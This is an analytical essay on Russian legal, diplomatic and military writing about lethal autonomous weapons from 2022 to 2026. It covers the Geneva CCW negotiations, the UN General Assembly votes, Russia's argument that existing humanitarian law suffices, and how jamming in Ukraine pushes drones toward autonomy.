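# Russian scholarly writing on autonomous weapons after the invasion of Ukraine, 2022 to 2025

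## The writers, the Geneva talks and the UN votes

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. States dispute the definition, and since 2014 they have argued in Geneva over whether such weapons need rules of their own. Russia holds that they do not. Since February 2022 it has defended that view while fighting a war in Ukraine in which both sides rely heavily on drones. Russian lawyers, diplomats and military engineers have kept writing about the subject during the war, usually under the abbreviation САС (*smertonosnye avtonomnye sistemy*, "lethal autonomous systems"). Many argue that existing law is enough, or draw lessons from the war about the weapons themselves. A smaller group calls for firmer human control.

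### Where the writing appears

How close Russian authors are to the state depends a good deal on where they publish. The Diplomatic Academy is part of the Foreign Ministry, which conducts the negotiations in Geneva, so its staff write about a policy their employer defends. IMEMO, the Primakov National Research Institute of World Economy and International Relations, belongs to the Russian Academy of Sciences and gets most of its money from the state. It publishes a peer-reviewed academic journal, *Mirovaya ekonomika i mezhdunarodnye otnosheniya* (World Economy and International Relations). The state founded the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a think tank, by presidential order in 2010, with the Foreign Ministry among the founders.

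PIR Center, a private Moscow institute that began in 1994 with work on nuclear non-proliferation, is legally the most separate of these from the government, but its personnel have closer ties to it. In *Man against machine*, a survey of the Russian and Western debates, Lipova (2021) introduces the specialist Vadim Kozyulin as both a PIR Center project director and a professor at the Academy of Military Sciences.

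The Defence Ministry publishes *Voennaya Mysl* (Military Thought), where officers and military scientists discuss how to fight future wars. *Vooruzhenie i Ekonomika* (Armament and Economics) covers the planning and cost of weapons programmes, and many of its authors come from military research institutes. Articles in these two journals are good evidence of what Russian engineers think is feasible, but much weaker evidence of what the government has decided. Legal articles appear mostly in specialist journals such as *Voennoe pravo* (Military Law) and *Pravo v vooruzhennykh silakh* (Law in the Armed Forces), with an occasional article in a general law review.

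All of these writers are subject to a Russian law that has punished "discrediting" the armed forces since March 2022, and most publications use the government's term for the war, the "special military operation". Readers can therefore infer very little about an author's views from their silence on Russian conduct in Ukraine.

### What counts as autonomous

Autonomy is more useful as a description of a weapon's functions than of the weapon as a whole. An aircraft can take off, follow a route and land by itself while a person still picks every target. The functions that matter for the law are selecting a target and attacking it, which specialists call the critical functions. Lipova prefers the Russian lawyer N.A. Sinyaeva's definition of an autonomous weapon as any weapon with autonomy in its critical functions.

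Lipova also uses a common three-way scale: a human in the loop (the weapon needs a person's decision to fire), on the loop (a person watches and can intervene) and out of the loop. South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry robot can recognise an intruder and take aim, but she says an operator still confirms the shot. She also cites the British roboticist Noel Sharkey, who argues that operators short of time tend to accept the computer's recommendation and suppress their doubts. If he is right, a person in the loop may have little control over the weapon.

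Nadibaidze (2022), in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, distinguishes autonomy from automation. An automated system follows detailed rules that its makers wrote for a known task, while an autonomous one works without them, which makes it more flexible and harder to predict. Russian military authors often use *avtomatizatsiya* or "robotization" for both, so a Russian article about "robotized" weapons may concern only remote control.

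The International Committee of the Red Cross promotes international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how wars are fought. It now defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors compare the surroundings with a general profile of a target, and a match triggers the strike. That person does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. An older Red Cross wording, which Lipova quotes, also required the weapon to seek out targets on its own and operate outside fixed limits of space and time, in quickly changing circumstances. A ship's defensive gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles fits the newer definition far more easily than the older one. Whether to count existing defensive systems of this kind is one of the points on which the Geneva talks have stuck.

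### The debate before the invasion

In 2021 Lipova found that Russian and Western experts agreed on most of the main questions. The Western discussion was much livelier and focused more on ethics, while Russian authors kept to practical problems of regulation. In her abstract she writes that both groups agree that present IHL cannot adequately deal with LAWS, but in her conclusion she attributes that view to only some of the researchers. Even the weaker version is hard to reconcile with the official Russian position, though nobody seems to have objected to it.

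The writers she surveys held varied views. B.Yu. Dereshko proposed in 2018 to regulate LAWS through an additional protocol to the Geneva convention on conventional weapons, roughly what Russia would refuse eight years later. V.N. Plaksa wanted constant human control, especially over the choice of targets, because he thought machines could not tell civilians from combatants. A.Yu. Skuratova and E. Korolkova saw arguments on both sides. Robots process information fast and might spare soldiers' lives, but a machine without emotion also lacks empathy and could prove exceptionally cruel. Kozyulin worried about the loss of human decision-making, strategic stability and how little time commanders would have to react. He nevertheless thought a complete ban would be extremely difficult, since states could not agree on what a lethal autonomous system was, or even on what a weapon was.

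Nadibaidze, whose study was published in January 2022, noticed a contradiction in official Russian statements. Diplomats told the United Nations that LAWS were a technology of the future, but in May 2021 the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, had told a Russian audience that the country had begun producing robots able to fight by themselves. She takes this as a sign that political, diplomatic and military circles had not agreed on the matter. Officials may also have tailored their statements to each audience. Shoigu's announcement is poor evidence of capability, since by her assessment Russia was better at remote control and automation than at machine learning.

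### The convention and its consensus rule

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The chair of the talks, Robert in den Bosch, explained its structure in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing he gave in New York in 2025. A framework convention holds the general provisions, and five protocols cover particular kinds of weapon. A treaty on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) within the CCW would most naturally be a sixth protocol. The convention has 128 parties, including all the major military powers.

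Informal meetings on LAWS began in 2014. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which started work the next year. Despite its name, the group is open to every party, and its "experts" are largely national delegations.

The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so in practice one state can block a text that the other 127 accept. It can also use the threat of blocking to bargain over both substance and procedure. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, describes how this worked at the annual meeting of November 2024. Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only on the understanding that each non-governmental organisation could speak once, informally, after states had finished discussing every item of substance. Austria, Germany, Ukraine, the United States and others refused. The dispute took up almost all of the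 first of the meeting's three days, and the meeting went ahead informally.

In den Bosch defends the rule, and his argument deserves some weight. He would rather take longer and keep every state involved than get a quick agreement with little support among the militarily significant states. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the countries that build them would mostly restrain countries that had no plans to do so. According to Varella, Brazil answered at the 2024 meeting that the presence of all the major players is an advantage but not an absolute value, and cannot excuse indefinite delay. The underlying disagreement is about whether the holdouts will ever change their position.

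### Geneva from March 2022 to November 2026

The GGE met on 7 March 2022, eleven days after the invasion began. Russia objected to proceeding formally, and delegates did much of the week's work in informal session. The report the group adopted that July recorded states' proposals without choosing among them. In May 2023 the group went further, agreeing that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. It listed limits on targets, duration and area of operation among the ways to ensure compliance. The agreement mostly restated existing duties, which probably explains why it passed.

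In November 2023 the parties gave the group a new mandate, the first to last three years. The group was to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The mandate left open whether this instrument would be a binding treaty or a political declaration, which allowed both supporters and opponents of a treaty to agree to it.

In den Bosch turned the task into a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each session. It covered what LAWS are, how IHL applies to them, what to prohibit or regulate, further measures, and who is accountable. The 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed concrete limits, including self-destruct mechanisms and a cap on the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself. To illustrate the remaining difficulty, In den Bosch asked whether an operator taking the device out of its box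 counts as human intervention. He thought it probably did not, but that someone had to define what does.

Support for the draft grew. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Brazil spoke in September 2025 for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, and a year later the number had passed 70. But Russia and the United States were still resisting any new binding instrument when Reuters (2026) reported on the talks in March, both arguing that existing laws suffice.

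On 5 September 2026 the group adopted its final report. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes this as an agreement among nearly 130 countries on a definition of LAWS, and as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the same report heavily watered down and, citing a Washington Post article of 26 September, blames both countries for weakening it. The two descriptions are compatible, because nearly 130 is the convention's whole membership and adoption by consensus means only that no member objected.

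The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) describes this as another dispute over the rights of observers. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged delegates in a video message to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

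Løvold gives the fullest account of what happened to the text after that. He writes for Lex International and clearly wants a treaty, and he relies partly on what delegates told one another in the corridors for his account of the closed meetings. The successive wordings are still worth following because they show the whole dispute.

The week began with a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A clear majority backed it, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Under a heavily qualified sentence now in the text, the protocol would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

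On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol". Nobody could quite explain the term, since the CCW is itself a framework convention. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. During the night the majority made several concessions. It first changed the framework protocol to a plain protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol. The next version dropped that presumption and referred to an instrument with binding and non-binding "elements".

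At about two on Saturday morning, the draft on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer committed the conference to a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. The conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A later meeting will have to settle the instrument's legal force, again by consensus.

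Løvold blames Russia and the United States together in his headline. In his chronology, both governments weaken the text during the week and the majority makes concessions to win over both, but all the refusals he records on the last night are Russian. The news reports also differ on who was responsible. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), which mentions a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, attributes the weaker outcome to Russia's opposition, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) names the United States as well. On this evidence, American resistance helped make the text non-committal, and Russia then removed the word "negotiate". It is unclear whether the United States would have accepted the two o'clock version if Russia had.

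### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly, by contrast, adopts disarmament resolutions by majority, so no single country can block one, but the resolutions do not bind states. Draft resolutions go first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and some weeks later to the full Assembly, so there are two vote counts each year. Austria has led the resolutions on LAWS.

| Resolution | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly | Against in the full Assembly |
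|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164–5–8, 1 November | 152–4–11, 22 December | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161–3–13, 5 November | 166–3–15, 2 December | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156–5–8, 6 November | 164–6–7, 1 December | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Small changes in the vote totals mean little, because they depend on which delegations were present. According to the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, the five extra votes in favour in 2024 came from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada.

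Russia voted against all three resolutions. Before the first vote, its delegate told the committee that the draft was aimed at undermining the GGE, according to the United Nations record. The resolutions were modest. The first put LAWS on the Assembly's agenda for the following year. The second arranged informal talks in New York in 2025, open to non-governmental organisations as well as states (Klare, 2024, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). In the third, the Assembly called on the CCW parties to work towards completing their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations".

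In the third vote, in 2025, the United States and Israel joined Russia in voting no. Israel had abstained in 2024, while Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) lists the United States neither among that year's opponents nor among its 15 abstainers. Ukraine, which had abstained in 2024 along with the three Baltic states, is not among the opponents or abstainers listed for 2025 in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China abstained in both years, but its abstentions do not amount to agreement with Moscow, because it had told the CCW meeting of November 2024 that it could support negotiating a concise legal instrument once states shared an understanding of what LAWS are. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 states in favour in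 what is evidently the committee vote of autumn 2026.

A separate series of resolutions concerns military uses of AI in general. It began with resolution 79/239, which the Assembly adopted in December 2024, the same month as the easily confused 79/62. The 2025 text passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Belarus abstained, though it had sided with Russia in all three Assembly votes on LAWS.

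## The case that existing law is enough

Russia's votes against the UN resolutions follow from a legal argument it had worked out before the invasion. In a 2021 paper for the GGE, Russia called existing regulation sufficient and said that IHL did not need to be adapted to highly autonomous weapons. It gave the fullest version of this argument in its 2024 submission on LAWS to the UN Secretary-General.

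Two specialists connected with PIR Center defend nearly the same position. PIR Center credits Andrey Malov with a chapter in its yearbook, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024). Vadim Kozyulin works at the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy and, according to PIR Center (2026), sits on the centre's executive board. In *Военный искусственный интеллект* (Military Artificial Intelligence), the slides for a lecture he gave on 2 April 2026, he reaches seven conclusions about LAWS, most of them consistent with the ministry's position.

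### The Russian definition

In its 2024 submission, Russia defines a LAWS as a fully autonomous unmanned device "other than ordnance" that carries out combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator". Malov quotes a slightly different translation, in which the devices "are not munitions". Malov also cites working paper CCW/GGE.1/2023/WP.5, which presents the concept for developing and using AI weapons that the Russian armed forces have had since 2022. Gerald Mako describes this concept as a set of internal guidelines on human accountability in *No New Rules Needed* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war institute at the US Military Academy.

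Malov starts with a definition for the sensible reason that the talks will stay speculative until states agree on what they are discussing. Russia also fears that one group of states could use a loose definition to label weapons "good" or "bad" to suit itself. The Russian Federation (2018) had already wanted to separate highly automated weapons in service from future LAWS.

The definition covers too little. It excludes loitering munitions, armed drones that wait over an area and destroy themselves in striking a target, even if software picks the target. It also excludes any weapon whose operator takes some part in the mission. That leaves reusable robots that do a whole job alone, and Malov reports that opponents of a ban hold that true LAWS do not yet exist. Oddly, the definition would also seem to include a driverless supply truck, because it covers support missions and does not mention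 choosing or attacking targets.

The gap for loitering munitions matters most, because armies already use them. Bode et al. (2023) give them as an example of weapons that could qualify as autonomous and are reportedly appearing in more conflicts. Kozyulin himself lists the Harop, an Israeli loitering munition, on a slide of LAWS "precursors" and calls the drones that fought over Nagorno-Karabakh prototypes of LAWS. A treaty based on the official definition would not cover any of these weapons.

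### Rules that already apply

IHL forbids attacks on civilians, indiscriminate attacks and attacks that would cause disproportionate civilian harm, whatever the weapon. A commander who sends a machine that cannot tell a bus from a troop carrier into a busy town breaks existing law. Russia adds that the person planning the operation must decide whether and how to use the weapon, so the rules always bind someone. This is the strongest part of the Russian case. Most supporters of a treaty accept that IHL applies, but they doubt that states will draw the same practical conclusions from general rules when a machine chooses the target.

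Russia has since come close to conceding the point. In a June 2026 working paper on military AI in general, it says states must have a "unified and clear understanding" of how existing norms work in practice before they can fulfil their obligations. If that is right, the present rules do not yet give states enough guidance, and the dispute is over whether to put the missing guidance in a binding text, which is a much smaller disagreement than the official language suggests.

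Kozyulin is also less certain than his employer. In the last of his seven conclusions, he says the task ahead is to find out whether existing law suffices, whether states need binding norms, and which ones. A year earlier, in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Military Power Potential*, Kozyulin and Sidorova (2025) judged military AI and nuclear weapons about equal in their effect on a state's military power, but noted that a system of rules and controls governs nuclear arms, while military AI so far has no political or ethical limits. They do not say that it has no legal limits, so this does not strictly contradict the ministry, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the existing rules are complete.

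Malov sets a demanding test for any new treaty restriction on a type of weapon. Supporters of the restriction must clearly show that the weapon is so destructive that no use of it could satisfy the basic rules of IHL, for instance because it strikes indiscriminately or inflicts needless suffering. Hardly any autonomous weapon could be restricted under this test, because a single lawful use is enough to rule a restriction out. For example, a machine that attacks only warships on an otherwise empty sea can comply with IHL.

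The test does not fit the CCW, the convention that Malov wants to protect. One of the CCW's protocols restricts landmines without banning them all. In a November 2024 CCW paper, the Russian Federation (2024) praised this protocol as an effective mechanism against the improper use of mines, and in the same sentence called mines a legitimate and necessary means of defence for many states. Russia therefore accepts special rules for a weapon that can comply with IHL. Malov's test may be reasonable for a total ban, but it cannot be a requirement for every restriction.

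The same paper contains the "existing law" argument for several other weapons. Russia opposes revising the protocol on incendiary weapons, says present rules can deal with the risks of anti-vehicle mines, and considers explosive weapons in populated areas sufficiently regulated. This position is consistent, but because the conclusion is the same for each weapon, it probably depends little on anything specific to autonomy.

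### Weapon reviews that nobody checks

Much of the Russian case depends on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state to check whether a new weapon would break international law. Malov presents the protocol as a way to prevent misuse. The review takes place while a state studies, develops or buys a weapon, so in principle it can stop an unlawful one before anyone uses it.

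Article 36 does not specify how states should conduct the review, and they need not publish the result. Russia regards this as an advantage. It wrote in June 2026 that the article allows a flexible approach suited to each country's capabilities, and it rejects a universal procedure for LAWS as unnecessary. It would accept a voluntary exchange of good practice, as long as it protected national security and trade secrets.

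Malov is more open about the weakness of the reviews. He concedes that they are "beyond any kind of international oversight", that no established standards exist for them, and that the vast majority of states have no review procedure, although the law requires one. He still calls a mandatory mechanism redundant and recommends that more states join the protocol and drop their reservations to it. More states would then have a duty that, by his own account, most states now neglect. This seems the weakest step in the argument, because Russia cites the reviews as the reason nobody needs a new safeguard.

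### The Martens Clause

Many supporters of a ban appeal to the Martens Clause, the rule that people in war stay protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience even where no treaty applies. They argue that letting a machine decide to kill violates both, however accurate the machine is. The clause is named after Fyodor Martens, a professor at St Petersburg, and Malov mentions the Russian connection.

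Malov sets out the Russian reading, in which the clause applies only to human conduct. That includes decisions about programming and using a weapon but not what the weapon then does, since nobody can demand humanity of a machine. This is hard to fault as a point about law, but it weakens the opposing case less than Malov supposes. An opponent of LAWS can agree that the clause binds people and still argue that a person acts inhumanely by handing the decision to a machine. Malov's reading does not rule out that objection, because it expressly applies the clause to decisions about use.

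His second argument is that humanity and conscience cannot by themselves justify a ban. The Russian Foreign Ministry later made the same argument in almost the same words. In its *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), a speech of 6 November explaining Russia's vote in the First Committee, the delegate denied that these principles and human rights law alone were the "absolute and only sufficient condition for the introduction of restrictive and prohibitive regimes". Malov's chapter, published nearly seven months earlier, has the identical phrase in a sentence that appears twice.

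Malov was evidently repeating an official formula, since Nadibaidze quotes a close variant from a Russian paper of 2021. His chapter is useful because he gives reasons that diplomats leave out and reports objections fairly, but his agreement with the ministry is not independent support for its view. The formula is a reply to the claim that a single reason is sufficient. Few opponents need to make that claim, because they can cite legal, military and ethical reasons together.

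### Responsibility and human control

According to all the Russian texts, a person must answer for what a weapon does. In the 2024 submission, that person is the official who assigns the mission and orders the weapon's use. This official must have adequate knowledge of how the weapon works. Developers and manufacturers answer for their own decisions. Kozyulin told his Moscow audience that AI is merely a tool and that only humans are responsible for killing.

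Naming the responsible person is easier than proving that he did wrong. Malov reports an objection from Human Rights Watch and others that a court could hardly hold a commander accountable for a machine's unlawful act if he could not have foreseen it. The natural reply is to build machines whose behaviour people can predict and reconstruct. Yet in its 2025 submission on military AI, the Russian Federation rejected "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" as concepts with no general relation to law, even though it listed "increased reliability" as a means of human control in the same document. Kozyulin counts AI's poor explainability among its dangerous defects in military use. The principle that someone is responsible is of little help to investigators who cannot find out why a weapon fired.

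Russia also accepts that people must keep control over LAWS, but control need not mean a finger on the trigger. The 2024 submission contains a list of acceptable methods, which Russia repeated in 2025 and 2026:

- greater reliability and tolerance of faults
- limits on the types of target
- limits on duration, geographical area and scale of use
- timely intervention and deactivation
- testing in real operating conditions
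- admitting only trained people to operate the system
- control over production
- control over sorting and disposal

There is a good argument for indirect control. A commander who confines a weapon to one kind of target in a small area for ten minutes may have more influence over the outcome than an operator with two seconds to approve a computer's suggestion. The GGE endorsed limits of this kind in 2023. A single rule for every weapon could also suit some weapons badly, since operators have very different chances to intervene with a torpedo than with a drone over a town.

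But Russia leaves "specific forms and methods" to each state, and nothing in the list makes any one method compulsory. The list includes factory quality control and proper disposal, neither of which gives anyone influence over a particular attack. Elsewhere in the submission Russia asks for more, including continuous monitoring by an operator who can stop the mission. This is hard to reconcile with a definition of LAWS as machines that work without any operator involvement, because a weapon that met the monitoring standard would apparently not be a LAWS. Russia could avoid this contradiction because it would let "the upper-level control system" intervene in place of a human operator, but that system might itself be a machine.

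Most supporters of regulation want a common standard, usually "meaningful human control", which would require a person to keep real influence over each use of force. Malov objects that deciding how much control is meaningful would be a value judgement and "purely arbitrary", so states could use the phrase against their rivals. By 2025 Russia had extended the objection to "context-appropriate human control and judgement", which is nearly the wording that the chair of the Geneva talks had put in his draft as common ground.

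Vagueness is a real problem in a rule that soldiers have to follow, but a government that relies on IHL cannot treat it as decisive, because the existing rules are full of value judgements. They prohibit "excessive" civilian harm and "unnecessary" suffering, and armies, courts and lawyers have spent decades clarifying those terms. Russian opinion is not unanimous either. The scholar Evseev defends meaningful human control, and according to Nadibaidze, Russia itself accepted in 2017 that the concept might be useful to the talks, then turned against it over the next two years.

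### Whether machines would obey the law better

The Russian authors also argue that autonomy has advantages. They say a machine does not panic or take revenge, and Malov, reporting the view of Russia and other opponents of a ban, adds that better aim could spare civilians. In the 2024 submission, Russia calls it "common knowledge" that LAWS can be more effective than human operators and make fewer errors. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that no LAWS exist, because Russia dismisses the dangers as premature speculation but treats the benefits as established. Russia also lists the operator's "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes" among human weaknesses, though those attitudes sometimes make a soldier refuse an unlawful order.

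Kozyulin starts with how badly people behave in war. One slide covers the weapons that struck civilian sites in the Nagorno-Karabakh conflict, including heavy artillery, Grad rockets, cluster munitions and Scud missiles. He quotes Peter Maurer, then president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, who said he had never seen a war without violations of the Geneva Conventions. Kozyulin then notes what a machine would need to follow each principle of IHL. It would need pattern recognition and a library of images to tell soldiers from civilians, and computing power and "the ability to assess military advantage" to judge proportionality.

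In that last entry, he assumes what he has to prove. Recognising a tank is a technical problem on which engineers are making steady progress, but weighing a tank against the family in the next house is a judgement on which reasonable officers disagree. At the same seminar, Yulia Tseshkovskaya, head of marketing at the company Evocargo, warned that AI may mistake a civilian object for a military one and that human values are extremely hard to formalise. She also said that the more autonomous a system is, the more cleverly it gets round restrictions.

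Mako tests the Russian claims against the war in Ukraine. Since mid-2025 Russian forces have flown small drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, so the operator keeps control despite jamming. These drones easily meet the Russian standard of control, because a person watches the video feed and can break off the attack at any moment. Mako writes that Russian forces have deliberately used them to hunt civilians. He reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120 per cent more than the year before. Russia stated in its 2025 submission that its armed forces "adhere strictly" to IHL.

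Mako concludes that AI-enhanced weapons are more likely to weaken respect for the law than to strengthen it, but this evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. People steer these drones, and the casualty figures do not separate drones with AI from those without. A defender of autonomy could even argue that the human operator was the problem. The evidence is much stronger against the idea that human control and existing law are sufficient safeguards, since both were present and neither protected the victims. A treaty on LAWS would not have protected them either, since deliberate attacks on civilians are already war crimes.

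### Why a ban might fail

Before the war, Kozyulin thought a complete ban would be extremely difficult. He now calls it impossible. On one slide he lists four obstacles without explaining them: lack of trust, the impossibility of verification, limited radio links and electronic warfare (jamming or faking radio and navigation signals).

A treaty on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify, because the same drone can wait for an operator's command or attack by itself depending on its software, and an inspector cannot tell which by looking at the airframe. A state that expects its enemies to cheat will not give up autonomous attack. Armies want autonomy because a drone that loses radio contact with its operator must either finish the attack alone or fail.

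These difficulties are serious for a ban on owning or developing LAWS, but less so for rules on use, such as a prohibition on machines that target people or a limit on how long a weapon may search. Investigators can sometimes establish afterwards how an army used a weapon, as they do for other violations. The Russian alternative is also hard to verify, because outsiders cannot inspect a secret Article 36 review, just as they cannot inspect a drone's software.

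### Geneva against New York

Malov and the ministry want the whole subject kept in the CCW, which they say balances humanitarian concerns against defence needs and includes the states that build these weapons. Malov points to the convention on cluster munitions, which a group of states negotiated outside the CCW. He calls that experience controversial and fears that repeating it would split the UN's disarmament work again.

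The Russian delegate made the diplomatic version of this case on 6 November 2024, the day after the First Committee vote. He accused the sponsors of the resolution on LAWS of launching a "parallel discussion track" in New York and saw no "added value" in the informal consultations planned there. He complained that the resolution switched between "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "autonomous weapons systems", which could confuse the search for a definition in Geneva, and that it dwelt on dangers and ignored benefits. To those who wanted to include more countries, he answered that the GGE was already open to states outside the convention and to relevant international bodies.

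The GGE's record complicates that last claim. Moyes (2023), in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles*, reports that the GGE excluded observer states, international organisations and civil society from the room on the final day of its May 2023 session, at Russia's insistence. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, objects more generally to the veto that the consensus rule gives each great power. Malov partly agrees. He admits that the discussions have made little progress and largely lack a goal, and he proposes best practices or recommendations as a remedy.

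Russia's own wording has helped keep the goal unclear. It welcomed the GGE's mandate for 2024 to 2026 as a "discussion mandate", although the text required the group to formulate elements of an instrument. In a June 2026 paper, Russia asked for another mandate. The same paper proposes the UN Disarmament Commission for a wider dialogue on military AI. That commission also meets in New York but works by consensus, so Russia seems to object much more to majority voting than to New York itself.

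In an analysis of Russian statements in Geneva from 2014 to March 2022, Nadibaidze traces Russia's position to its idea of itself as a great power, which implies a world with several centres of power and an equal say for Russia in running it. On this reading, "politicisation" means that other states are setting the terms, and leaving control to each state protects Russia from interference. She also notes that military advantage alone does not easily explain the position, because Russia was behind the United States and China in AI and might have been expected to welcome limits on its rivals.

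The 2026 working paper fits Nadibaidze's account well. In it, Russia complains that Western standards for "responsible" military AI would leave those who wrote them completely free to act while holding back "undesirable" countries. Kozyulin also offers a simpler explanation, that a state that is behind its rivals and expects them to break a treaty nobody can verify has good reason to refuse limits. Nadibaidze does not claim that identity alone causes the policy. Now that Russia is at war, the wish to keep useful weapons probably explains more of it than it did when she wrote.

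## What military authors learn from drones in Ukraine

Russian officers and engineers write about radars that detect small drones too late, enemy drones that keep flying under jamming and commanders who take too long to order a strike, and they propose autonomy as a remedy. They seldom write about LAWS as a legal category. They write far more about Ukrainian and Western equipment than about Russian equipment, so the most detailed evidence on Russia's autonomous drones comes from Ukrainian investigators and American researchers.

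### How jamming leads to autonomy

In the summer of 2022 *Voennaya Mysl* published an article by Lieutenant General G.V. Yeryomin and Colonel S.N. Chorny on defence against drones. The American research organisation CNA included it, with two other pieces from the journal, in its collection *Translations of Russian Military Journal Articles on War, AI, and Autonomy* (2022). The two officers draw on the fighting in Libya, Syria, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and on experiments they do not describe. They say bluntly that Russia's radars often miss small, slow, low-flying drones, its longer-range missiles cost too much to use against them, and its jammers fall short in frequency range, power and reaction time.

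These military authors see reliance on radio as the weakness of small drones. The operator's ground station gives off signals that are easy to detect, and interference can cut both the control link and satellite navigation. They therefore propose a "barrier" of mixed units where enemy drones are most likely to fly. Jammers would act first, and anti-aircraft weapons would shoot down any drones that got through.

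An enemy facing such a barrier has a reason to build a drone that does not need radio. An ordinary attack drone sends video to its operator by radio and receives steering commands back. This link is often weakest near the end of the flight, when the drone is low, far from its operator and close to any jammers guarding the target. A fibre-optic cable can replace the radio link, but it adds weight and limits range. The alternative is machine vision, software that recognises or follows an object in the camera image, so that the drone can finish the attack by itself.

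Machine vision solves only part of the jamming problem, because the software helps only on a drone's final approach. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites the head of a Ukrainian drone company, who complained in 2024 that Russia had put its jammers along the front line instead of near the targets. Drones then had trouble staying connected from launch and could fail before reaching the final approach.

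*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a 2026 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone made of foam and plywood, steers itself over the last part of its flight. An operator who sees a moving truck on his screen can lock on to it. The software then tracks the same patch of contrast and movement from frame to frame and steers the drone to keep it in view. If a jammer cuts the link a few hundred metres from the truck, the operator's screen goes blank, but the drone keeps correcting its course and can still hit the truck.

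The operator found and chose the target, a truck, while the software followed it and steered the drone. The software cannot recognize a truck. Once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack, even if civilians walk up to the truck in the last few seconds.

This drone is not a LAWS under the Red Cross definition, because a person selected the particular truck. The Russian definition also excludes it, both because it is a munition and because its operator took part in the mission. The result changes if engineers remove the radio, train the software to recognise trucks and launch the same airframe to search a district.

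| | Operator locks on, then loses the link | No radio, drone searches an area |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the target | The operator | The software, from types of object it has learned |
| Who follows it and steers | The software, after lock-on | The software |
| Who can call off the attack | Nobody, once the link is gone | Nobody, after launch |
| LAWS under the Red Cross definition | No | Yes |
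| LAWS under the Russian definition | No | No, because it is a munition |

Software can also lose its assigned target. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition, locked on to an armoured vehicle but swerved at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. This is better treated as a malfunction than as target selection, but it shows that a drone may not hit the target a human chose at lock-on.

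### Burenok on taking people out of the chain

Early in the war, some senior officers expected something very different from what followed. In the broadest of the three articles that CNA translated, Lieutenant General A.V. Sergeantov and two co-authors thought large-scale wars unlikely before 2030. They expected long-range "non-contact" strikes, the end of continuous front lines, AI that helped commanders decide, and networks that linked reconnaissance to weapons. They argued from military theory and from events in Libya, Syria and Kazakhstan, and named no particular drone.

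Vasily Burenok, a professor and doctor of technical sciences who publishes in *Vooruzhenie i Ekonomika*, wrote in *On the Prospects for the Weapons, Military and Special Equipment Development* (2024) that the war had proved many forecasts wrong. By his account, armies in Ukraine move more slowly than armies did in the First World War, infantry does most of the fighting, and drones have become perhaps the decisive part of the system of weapons.

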